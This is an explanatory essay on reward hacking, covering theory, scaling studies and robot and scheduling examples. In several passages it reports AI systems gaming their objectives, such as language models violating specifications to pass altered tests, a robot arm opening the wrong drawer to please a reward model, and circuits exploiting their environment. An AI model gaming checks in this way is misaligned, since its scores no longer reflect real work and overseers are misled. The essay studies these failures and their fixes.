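Shortening a robot's objective does not reliably prevent unwanted methods, even though a designer might expect a robot with fewer goals to do less. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable in this example. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

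Leaving out detail can fail in the same way. Suppose the owner values cleaning the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, and the reward gives 1 point for each room. This simplification is harmless, but it wouldn't be if the kitchen were worth 3. The reward would then rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, by 2 points to 1, while the owner would value them at 2.5 and 3. Whether an omission is safe depends on how much the omitted things matter, and the shorter objective no longer contains that information.

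Restricting methods has a logical advantage over deleting terms from the objective. Deleting a term can create new reversals, where the proxy and the true reward rank two methods in opposite orders. Forbidding a method can only remove reversals, because every pair of methods that remains was there before. In the parcel example, removing the ability to rescan makes the scan count safe again, but no shorter version of "scans per hour" would.

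Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for one small job may not keep a system from acting against people's wider values. If the narrow reward is a proxy for those values, their theorem applies and the pair is hackable. They conclude that designers must limit the set of policies, limit the optimisation or do without reward maximisation. They also warn against reading too much into the result, because their definition is very strict.

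Restricting a system's methods does not by itself make a proxy safe. The theorem about finite sets guarantees that some safe proxy exists, not that the one in use is safe, and the scan count failed with only three methods. A digital controller already has only finitely many possible commands, so finiteness alone is not enough. The restriction must leave a set of methods without the harmful reversals, and someone has to know enough about the methods to choose that set. A restriction can also exclude good methods. If the engineer locks the arm into careful picking, the company loses 75 correct parcels an hour compared with fast picking. The practical ways of restricting a system differ a good deal in how much useful work they lose.

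Limiting the optimisation has drawbacks too. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops training before the true reward can start to fall. In experiments it prevented every such fall, but it gave up on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for certain families of policies, the true reward changes direction at most once as the pressure on the proxy increases. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best place to stop, which the paper calls the hacking threshold. Finding that place requires measuring the true reward, but designers use proxies mostly because the true reward is hard to measure.

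A planner can also choose a bad method because its model of the world is wrong, even if the score is perfect. If the model treats every parcel as a rigid box, for example, the planner may rank pulling a soft bag by one corner above lifting it from underneath, although the bag would tear. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines such errors in the same way as hackability. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real world. The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy on a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe model. The paper does derive a limit on how far ahead a planner can look without these reversals exceeding a chosen size. Restricting a planner to a short list of permitted motions is therefore less reliable protection if its model is poor.

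### What the definition leaves out

Hackability means that a bad change of method exists somewhere in the set, regardless of how likely a search is to find it. Skalse and colleagues describe it as "far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that their definition also counts methods with a low proxy score and great true value, such as solving climate change, which an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do along the way.

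How likely training is to find an unwanted method depends on how the search moves. If the sorting arm sometimes scans a parcel twice by accident, and each extra scan earns a reward, training can gradually strengthen the habit until the arm does nothing else. If rescanning earns a reward only after a long and unusual sequence of movements, random attempts may never reach it. No general formula gives this probability. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases from various fields of machine learning in which a system found a solution that surprised its makers, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. These cases show that searches do find such methods, both welcome and unwelcome. But the collection includes only cases chosen for being surprising, so it can't show how often this happens.

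The definition also doesn't take into account the size of the loss. Moving from fast picking to rescanning reduces the number of correct parcels by 470 an hour, while moving from the mixture to careful picking reduces it by 28. Both changes make a proxy hackable, although a manager might not notice the smaller loss. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the policy it produces is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic.

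*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a manager would complain about. The definition requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under a base policy, such as the way people currently do the job. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. With careful picking as the base, an arm that ends up rescanning is hacking its reward, because its true reward is 100 rather than 495, but an arm that ends up picking fast is not. The crude score for hours of picking also passes this test, since both methods that maximise it sort at least 495 parcels correctly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The newer definition is probably the better guide to whether a system has gone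 wrong in practice. The older one remains useful for a designer who can't predict where the search will end, because it covers every step on the way.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

The size of the loss can sometimes be calculated. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values, only some of which are included in the objective. Because resources are limited, the attributes can't all keep increasing together. The optimiser raises those in the objective as far as it can.

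Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and values their sum. The resource limit is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers put only A and B in the objective because those are easier to measure. Suppose A and B start at 1 and C and D start at 7, and the system then steadily shifts resources towards A and B. The starting values are invented, but the rest follows from the formula.

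| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True value (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so the objective appears to work. After the halfway point, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, ending below its starting level. The optimiser sacrifices diversity and well-being only because they use resources without adding to the score, so any plan that gives them up for slightly more revenue scores higher.

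Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles at a fixed point, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. That minimum may be tolerable. But the loss becomes arbitrarily large if moving far enough in any direction also eventually leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

The second condition explains why the same mistake can do much more harm in one system than in another. If the scan count doesn't measure whether parcels are sorted correctly, the arm can at worst sort none correctly and perhaps damage those within its reach. The worst outcome is much worse for a recommendation system with millions of users. The arm's physical limits reduce the damage but don't correct the error in its objective.

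"Consequences of Misaligned AI" also studies two remedies for objectives that leave out things people care about. In the first, the optimiser must hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But someone has to identify those attributes, and if that were easy, the objective could have mentioned them. In the second, a person regularly revises the objective to name whatever matters most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the steps are small and the optimiser never wastes resources. If it might waste them, the safest policy in the paper's model is to switch the machine off immediately.

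In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider this question for much more powerful systems. They concede that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective. They distinguish objectives that score only outcomes from those that score actions directly, as when designers train a machine by rewarding it for imitating a person. Scoring outcomes is attractive because the designer can reward a cure for a disease without knowing how to find one.

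Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind will do worse than an agent that knows nothing. Their example is a humanoid robot. With an untrained neural network, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward. The designer could avoid this only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want, or by limiting the agent's capabilities. In the paper's model, limiting capabilities can also produce valuable results.

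The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy, and that optimising an arbitrary goal would leave people far worse off than they are now. Neither assumption fits a sorting arm, which can bring about only a few outcomes, so the result does not show that narrow industrial robots are dangerous. It is more relevant to software agents that can do more with each new tool, though someone would still have to show that they meet the assumptions.

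### Do more capable systems exploit their scores more?

If a bad method is hard to find, a better search should be more likely to find it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each faulty reward, then measured how those policies scored on the intended reward. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, increasing it by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

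The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one such case, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let the controlled cars join, which slowed the others slightly, while larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, and a stationary car lowers the average only a little, since its speed can't fall below zero. But the stopped cars' journeys grew longer the whole time they waited.

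Other kinds of capability besides network size also mattered. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Longer training in Riverraid at first raised both rewards, then lowered the true one. More testing for the virus, which gave the policy better information, also slightly lowered the true reward. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, so a designer who checked only for that correlation would have approved the proxy.

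More capable systems did not always exploit a faulty reward more. Four of the nine faulty rewards caused no such fall in performance on the true objective. When the Riverraid reward favoured surviving with few shots, larger networks flew better and also earned more of the game's ordinary points. Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on the patient's priorities. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the true objective to be low cost for a patient with little money, but a patient who could afford the insulin would call it a success.

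Researchers have since tested the claim on language models, with results that at first seem to conflict. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by violating it. More capable models generally passed more often. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 54% of the altered tasks based on real software repairs. But within Anthropic's Claude family, the newer and more capable models passed less often than an older one, so a developer can evidently make a model more capable without making it more likely to violate the specification to pass tests.

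*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to isolating a cause by comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning. Across eight settings, the later model in every pair gamed its specification more often, by 32% to 170%. Part of this increase may reflect ability alone, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. Giving a finished model more reasoning effort had a weaker effect. The rate of gaming rose for all six models tested, but the error bars overlapped for three, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming.

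*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It gave models 30 large programming tasks with visible tests that checked features one at a time, and withheld other tests that combined the same features. Nearly all models did very well on the visible tests. Every model did worse on the hidden tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less. *SpecBench* treats this drop as a measure of reward hacking. Some of it was clearly exploitation, such as a supposed compiler that had memorised the test inputs. But applying the term to the whole drop is too broad, because a weak model may have tried to build a working system and failed.

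*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds less exploitation in larger models, in systems that handle both images and text. With the better of two reward designs, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. With the weaker design, the reward on average favored the wrong behavior even at that size, so a larger model did not make up for a bad reward.

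Whether the intended method was available explains much of the conflict. Zhong and colleagues deliberately made it impossible to pass by following the specification. Several of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings are similar, including one with too few valid sales to meet a quota. In such settings, greater ability can only help a model find an unintended method. In SpecBench, by contrast, every task has a known solution that passes both sets of tests, and a stronger model is more likely to find it. Greater capability lets a system use more methods, both good and bad.

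*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, each with five levels of difficulty and a built-in way to exploit it. For most models and puzzles, the rate of exploitation rose steadily as the puzzle became harder. A puzzle that is hard for one model may be easy for a stronger one, so comparing them on the same task can make the stronger model look safer than it would be on work at the edge of its ability. Companies tend to give stronger models harder work, so a low exploitation rate on last year's tasks is weak evidence about the rate on this year's.

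## How have learning robots met the measure and missed the task?

The boat in the lagoon and most of the other exploits described so far existed only in software. When a search tests its candidates on physical equipment, anything in the room that affects the score can also become part of the solution. An early example is an electronic circuit rather than a robot.

### A circuit that amplified its neighbours' signals

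*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce oscillators by artificial evolution. An oscillator is a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a design without capacitors. He connected ten transistors to a board of switches that a computer could set in less than a thousandth of a second. The computer tried many settings, measured each circuit's output and bred new settings from those that scored best.

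For any output above 60 cycles a second, the score was

score = a + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − |target − f|)

where a is the strength of the signal, f its average frequency and k a constant. The ratio is largest when the frequency stays steady, and the last bracket is largest when it is on target. The term a rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell needed it because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to build on.

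Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well even though their signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial. The scoring program took 20 measurements over only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and a stray signal could stay steady for that long.

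The score failed because it rewarded amplified noise and sampled the output too briefly to expose it. Layzell had also assumed that the signal would come from the circuit itself, but the test did not require this. The circuit exploited both its environment and a flawed objective, since the computers supplied the signal and the term a in the score rewarded it. Dharna and colleagues class the case only as exploitation of the environment.

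Some circuits worked as intended, but only in that laboratory. One needed the oscilloscope that was measuring it, because the instrument completed its path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These circuits produced the required output, so the score had not been gamed in any obvious way, but it included no test in a different room.

### A hand in front of the camera

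The simulated hand that hovered between a camera and an object came from work on learning from human judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward model to their choices, in place of a written reward formula, and reinforcement learning trained the policy on the model's scores. As the policy changed, the program selected new pairs for people to compare, choosing those where the reward model was least certain.

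This saves a lot of human effort. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which one person made in less than an hour.

In the grasping task, the judges were asked a sensible question but had only one camera angle to judge from. The researchers didn't have to change the goal to fix this. They added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

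The hovering hand is strategic even in the strict sense. Training used the reward model's scores and not people's reactions directly, but the reward model learned to score hovering highly from people's choices, and they chose those clips because of what they saw. The white lines are close to the test suggested earlier, in which an experimenter changes only what the other party can perceive, although OpenAI gives no rates from before and after the change. The radio circuit does not meet the definition, because its score did not depend on anyone's perception.

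### The wrong drawer

Robot researchers increasingly train policies with ready-made reward models that score video. One of these, Robometer, takes a written instruction and eight frames of a robot at work, and outputs a probability that the robot has succeeded. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigated what a policy learns from such scores.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm was instructed to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator recorded the drawers' true positions, but Robometer did not receive them.

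The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% and failed in some other way in the remaining 68.7%. Luo and colleagues trained it further in ten separate runs, five using Robometer's scores and five using the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run consisted of 5,040 attempts, and they tested every resulting policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

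Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, well within the margin of error. The starting policy, training method and number of attempts were the same, so the reward caused the difference. Opening the wrong drawer is therefore an unintended strategy by the test described earlier, in which an experimenter changes the score and repeats the selection.

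With three more runs for each reward, the Robometer policies still had 8.3 points more wrong-drawer failures than the policies trained on true completion. Training with another reward model, RoboReward-8B, raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points and success by only 5.9 points.

Other flawed reward models fail in a way that is easier to notice. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a policy on scores from a general model that processes images and text. The model often gave scores indicating success before the robot had finished the Assemble-Nut task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. A developer who checked the success rate would find this problem at once, unlike in the drawer experiment, where the success rate was rising.

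### An accuracy figure that hid the problem

Developers often check a reward model by measuring how often it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer did well overall, at 85%, but its rate was only 53.9% against wrong-drawer failures, close to the 50% expected by chance. Against all other failures, it was 91.4%.

The overall figure looked good because wrong-drawer failures were only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%:

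0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% = 85%

Most failures were attempts in which the arm achieved very little, and almost any reward model could tell those from a success.

Luo and colleagues then used Robometer to rescore recorded attempts with different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, still above the 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. Robometer's score thus depended heavily on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named.

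In the grasping experiment, the people judging the hand lacked information about depth, which white lines could provide. The drawer frames, by contrast, already showed which drawer had moved, so a better view would probably not have helped. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object.

### How training multiplies the mistake

The wrong-drawer failures grew because Robometer scored them far above the arm's usual failures. To see how this works, consider training that tries to maximise

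average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best solution to this problem has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Training multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then uses Z to rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

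The table applies this to the real starting rates, with invented rewards and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Starting share | Reward | exp(reward ÷ β) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 69.7 | 33% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 57.2 | 27% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 83.9 | 40% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both nearly double, while other failures become less common. Even if the reward model ranked success slightly higher, by giving the wrong drawer 0.6 instead of 0.7, the share of wrong-drawer failures would still grow from 14.1% to about 23%. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its reward is above the average for the attempts it can replace, which is below 0.3 in this example. Robometer's real scores followed the same pattern, averaging 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer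 failures and 0.32 over all attempts.

Luo and colleagues also traced where the wrong-drawer failures came from, in a further study with a different cabinet layout and a policy that had already received some training on reward models. They compared 2,560 pairs of attempts, one from before training on Robometer and one from after. Another kind of failure became a success in 302 pairs and a wrong-drawer failure in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures.

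Stopping training earlier would not have solved the problem in that study. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both rose on average at every checkpoint, so a shorter run would only have produced fewer of each. A rule that stops training when true success begins to fall would never have taken effect.

Much stronger optimisation, with a very small β, can reduce success because the highest-scoring outcomes crowd out the rest. Luo and colleagues produced this effect in smaller experiments where the network stayed fixed and training only selected among 24 patterns of random noise from which the policy generated its movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

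In these smaller experiments, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 combinations of task, reward model and training run. They increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with another reward model, LIV.

The formula is only approximate when training changes the whole network, because the policy can then learn movements it never made before. For the eight Robometer runs on the drawer, the formula predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increase was 10.2. For training on true completion, it predicted a small decrease, but these failures rose slightly. The formula seems to predict the direction of large effects fairly well, but their size less accurately.

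### Predicting an exploit before training

Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second task before any training, because an explanation that predicts a result is more convincing than one fitted to it afterwards. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour. When the arm stacked the decoy, it usually didn't stack the target.

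When the decoy was also nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube stood in one of the two positions. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the decoy stood in that favoured position, but not if the target did. In a third layout, the target was again in the less favoured position, and the decoy was nearly red in some attempts and blue in others. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy so low that the target's position had the higher average score across both decoys, so the researchers again predicted no increase in wrong stacks.

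All three predictions were correct. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the layout where the near-red decoy had the favoured position. In each of the other two layouts, they fell from 18% to zero. Training on true success in the first layout also eliminated wrong stacks, so the layout alone did not cause the increase.

Developers can use the same reasoning to check a reward model before training. They run the starting policy, have a person or a simulator label the outcomes, and see whether the reward model scores wrong-object failures above the attempts those failures can replace. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for the check, far fewer than a training run requires. It was correct in all nine of their main studies, although they applied it only after training in two.

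Its weak point is the phrase "the attempts they can replace". With the target in the favoured position, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so the comparison that worked for the drawer would have predicted an increase, which did not happen. Luo and colleagues knew that the right comparison was with correct stacks, which averaged 0.73, because they had studied how the policy chose between cubes. Someone checking an unfamiliar policy could easily make the wrong comparison.

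### Putting the other drawers back

If a failed attempt earns its score because the robot moved the wrong drawer, one fix is to remove that movement from the images. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state and returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position. They left the arm and the middle drawer as they were after the attempt. They then rendered the eight frames again and gave them to the same Robometer model.

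An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now looked like one that had opened nothing. On the starting policy's attempts, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-drawer failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. Three training runs on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same changes as training on true completion produced. On the stacking layout where Robometer had made performance worse, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared.

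Rendering the pictures a second time might have helped by itself, so Luo and colleagues also tried it without moving anything back. The wrong-object failures returned on both tasks. They also tested a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre. On the drawer task, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all of the original successes had nudged another drawer slightly, so the rule withheld reward from the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

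Because the repair erases the movement of other objects, it gives the arm no reason to leave them alone. An arm that opened both drawers would get the full reward. This was not a serious problem in the experiment, where the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points, similar to the rise with true completion. But the reward would need to include other objects if their owner cared about them being moved, as with a glass of water.

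The method also requires a simulator that can put objects back, so a developer who trains directly on a physical robot has only the original video. Luo and colleagues had some success with a small classifier trained on labelled outcomes, but a ready-made reward model is meant to make such labels unnecessary.

### Do exploits learned in simulation survive on hardware?

Luo and colleagues ran the simulated policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 robot arm in their laboratory. They built the cabinet to the same scale as the simulated one and matched the camera positions. They ran 120 trials per condition, divided equally among three trained policies in the conditions that involved training.

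| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, hardware | Wrong drawer, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The exploit carried over to the physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled after training on Robometer and hardly changed after training on true completion. The difference between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. An earlier trial with only 40 attempts per policy had found a difference in the same direction but was inconclusive. The repair also carried over to the physical arm.

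This transfer makes sense because pulling open the upper drawer is an ordinary movement that works on a real cabinet. The exploit relied on a fault in the reward model, not in the simulated physics, and that fault had already shaped the policy before it ran on the physical arm.

Exploits of faulty physics should transfer much less well. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated agents, trained to play hide-and-seek, that "surfed" on top of boxes. The software let them push themselves along without touching the ground, which a physical robot cannot do. In another of their cases, researchers trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent moved in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting, a trick that does not work in the real game.

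The evolved circuits had the opposite problem, since they relied on physical details that a simulation lacked. Bird and Layzell simulated some of the successful oscillators, including the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, but the simulated versions did not oscillate. Replacing the transistors in the real circuits with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. A method that depends so closely on one set of parts is unlikely to work on another machine.

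Exploits of simulator bugs may point to risks in real systems. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a designer's false assumption, and that designers make false assumptions about real systems too. In their hypothetical example, the designer of a program that manages road traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs, and a capable optimiser might find one. A robot can't exploit a simulator's bug after it leaves the simulator, but it may find a different bug if it keeps learning in the real world. A policy that no longer learns cannot search for new bugs, which is a practical reason to distinguish between deploying a finished policy and training on the job.

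Training on a physical arm with the reward model Robometer would probably produce wrong-drawer failures as well. Luo and colleagues did not try this, but they did use Robometer to score video of their hardware trials. For the policy before further training, it gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

### What about robots at work?

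The circuit, the simulated hand and the drawer robot all come from research laboratories. None is an example of such an exploit in a production robot, and a test with one cabinet cannot show how common these exploits are in factories or warehouses.

This kind of failure would also be hard to recognise in a warehouse. If an arm picks up the wrong bottle, the cause could be a dirty camera, a poor demonstration or a reward model that didn't account for the label. The developer could tell these apart by retraining the policy with a different reward, but would first need a reason to suspect the reward.

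The usual performance figures may not show when a robot has done the wrong task. On the physical arm, training on Robometer raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, which a buyer would see as an improvement. The extra wrong-drawer failures show up only if someone counts them separately from the attempts in which the arm achieved nothing. The distinction matters in a warehouse because after a failed grasp the item is still on the shelf and the robot can try again, while a wrong item may already be on its way to a customer.

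## What happens when software optimises a warehouse, a factory or a supply chain?

Before a picking arm reaches for an item, other software has chosen which order the item belongs to, which robot will carry it and how many units the warehouse keeps in stock. This software has no moving parts, so fences and speed limits can't restrain it, and one bad rule in it can affect thousands of orders. Firms have long used mathematical optimisers for this work, and researchers have now added learned policies to all its main branches: assigning jobs, routing fleets, scheduling machines and ordering stock.

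Two of four recent examples run in live businesses. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes the software that matches food orders with couriers at the delivery company DoorDash. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes stock ordering for Tmall, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The other two run in simulation. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes software that routes a fleet of warehouse robots, and *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (Lassoued, Gobachew and colleagues, 2026) describes software that schedules the machines in a workshop.

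| System | Objective | What the software chooses | Hard constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash dispatch (live) | Fast deliveries and little wasted courier time | Which courier takes which orders | Every assignment must be feasible |
| Tmall stock ordering (live) | Few days out of stock, short time in storage | How many units to order for each warehouse | No negative orders, and an upper limit |
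| Robot fleet (simulation) | Quick progress towards each robot's goal | Which robots plan their paths first | Paths must not collide |
| Workshop (simulation) | Early finish of the last job | Which job each machine takes next | Each job's steps in order, one job per machine at a time |

### Constraints and penalties

In the workshop problem, every job consists of steps on particular machines. A valid schedule has to satisfy

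start of next step ≥ start of this step + duration of this step

and two steps on the same machine must not overlap. Among the valid schedules, the software looks for the one with the smallest makespan, which is the time when the last job finishes.

A conventional solver searches only among valid schedules, so it can't finish the jobs sooner by scheduling a door to be painted before it is cut. Lassoued and colleagues keep this protection with a learned policy that picks from a short list of standard rules, such as "shortest operation first". A model of the workshop removes every impossible action before the chosen rule is applied.

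A penalty is weaker because the policy can sometimes earn a higher total reward by incurring it. In the fleet system, the reward falls when a robot's next several moves are all waits. Suppose the penalty for a stalled robot is 5 points, and the reward is 1 point for each metre the robots move closer to their goals. If leaving one robot stalled brings the others 8 metres closer, the total reward is 3 points higher, much as a reward for average speed favoured stopping cars on a slip road. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* makes the penalties larger on larger maps, where longer journeys would otherwise outweigh them.

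Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, used both a fixed rule and rewards to control charging in one experiment. They trained policies to decide when 40 simulated robots should recharge in a paper-goods warehouse, using records of 400,000 real orders. The software made robots charge at 20% battery or below, regardless of the reward. The warehouse also had a limit of 330 waiting retrieval orders, but only the rewards encouraged the learned policies to stay within it. One policy, trained with a penalty for long queues, let the queue reach 346 when the researchers switched off a rule that had interrupted charging during its training.

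### How a low average delay can strand an order

Scheduling software can obey every constraint and still produce a schedule nobody wants. Suppose a packing station handles one order at a time. An ordinary order arrives every ten minutes and takes ten minutes to pack. A rolled carpet, which takes thirty minutes to pack, arrives with the first of them. The software minimises the average time between an order's arrival and the start of packing. Packing the carpet before an ordinary order delays that order by thirty minutes, while packing it afterwards delays the carpet by only ten, so the software keeps postponing the carpet for as long as ordinary orders arrive.

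Whenever the station is free, the carpet and one ordinary order are waiting. Packing the ordinary order first delays the carpet by ten minutes, while packing the carpet first delays the ordinary order by thirty. The software therefore chooses the ordinary order. Ten minutes later, another ordinary order is waiting with the carpet, and the software makes the same choice.

Planning further ahead doesn't help the carpet. The station has no spare time, so packing the carpet delays every later order by thirty minutes. If the carpet follows k of the day's 48 ordinary orders, the total delay in minutes is

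10k + 30 × (48 − k) = 1,440 − 20k

This total is smallest when the carpet goes last. If the station never closes, the carpet waits indefinitely. Requiring every plan to include every order would not prevent this, because the software makes a new plan as orders arrive and can put the carpet last each time.

The constraint that does prevent it limits each order's own wait:

start of packing − arrival ≤ 120 minutes

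The solver now packs the carpet after twelve ordinary orders, exactly at the limit. The average delay rises from 9.8 to 24.5 minutes, so a manager looking only at the average would think the software had got worse.

A learned dispatcher might have a penalty for lateness instead of a fixed two-hour limit. Moving the carpet from the two-hour limit to the end of the day reduces total delay by 720 minutes, so a penalty worth 500 minutes is too small to prevent the move, but one worth 1,000 is enough. On a sixteen-hour day with 96 ordinary orders, the move cuts 1,680 minutes, and a penalty of 1,000 is too small. The fixed limit works on both days, but with too many carpets no schedule can meet it and someone has to relax it.

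The engineer could also change the score. If the software adds up the squares of the delays, the best place for the carpet is after four or five ordinary orders, however long the day is. Either repair would work here. Dharna and colleagues recommend revising the reward when the score is at fault and adding constraints when the environment allows too much, but they admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

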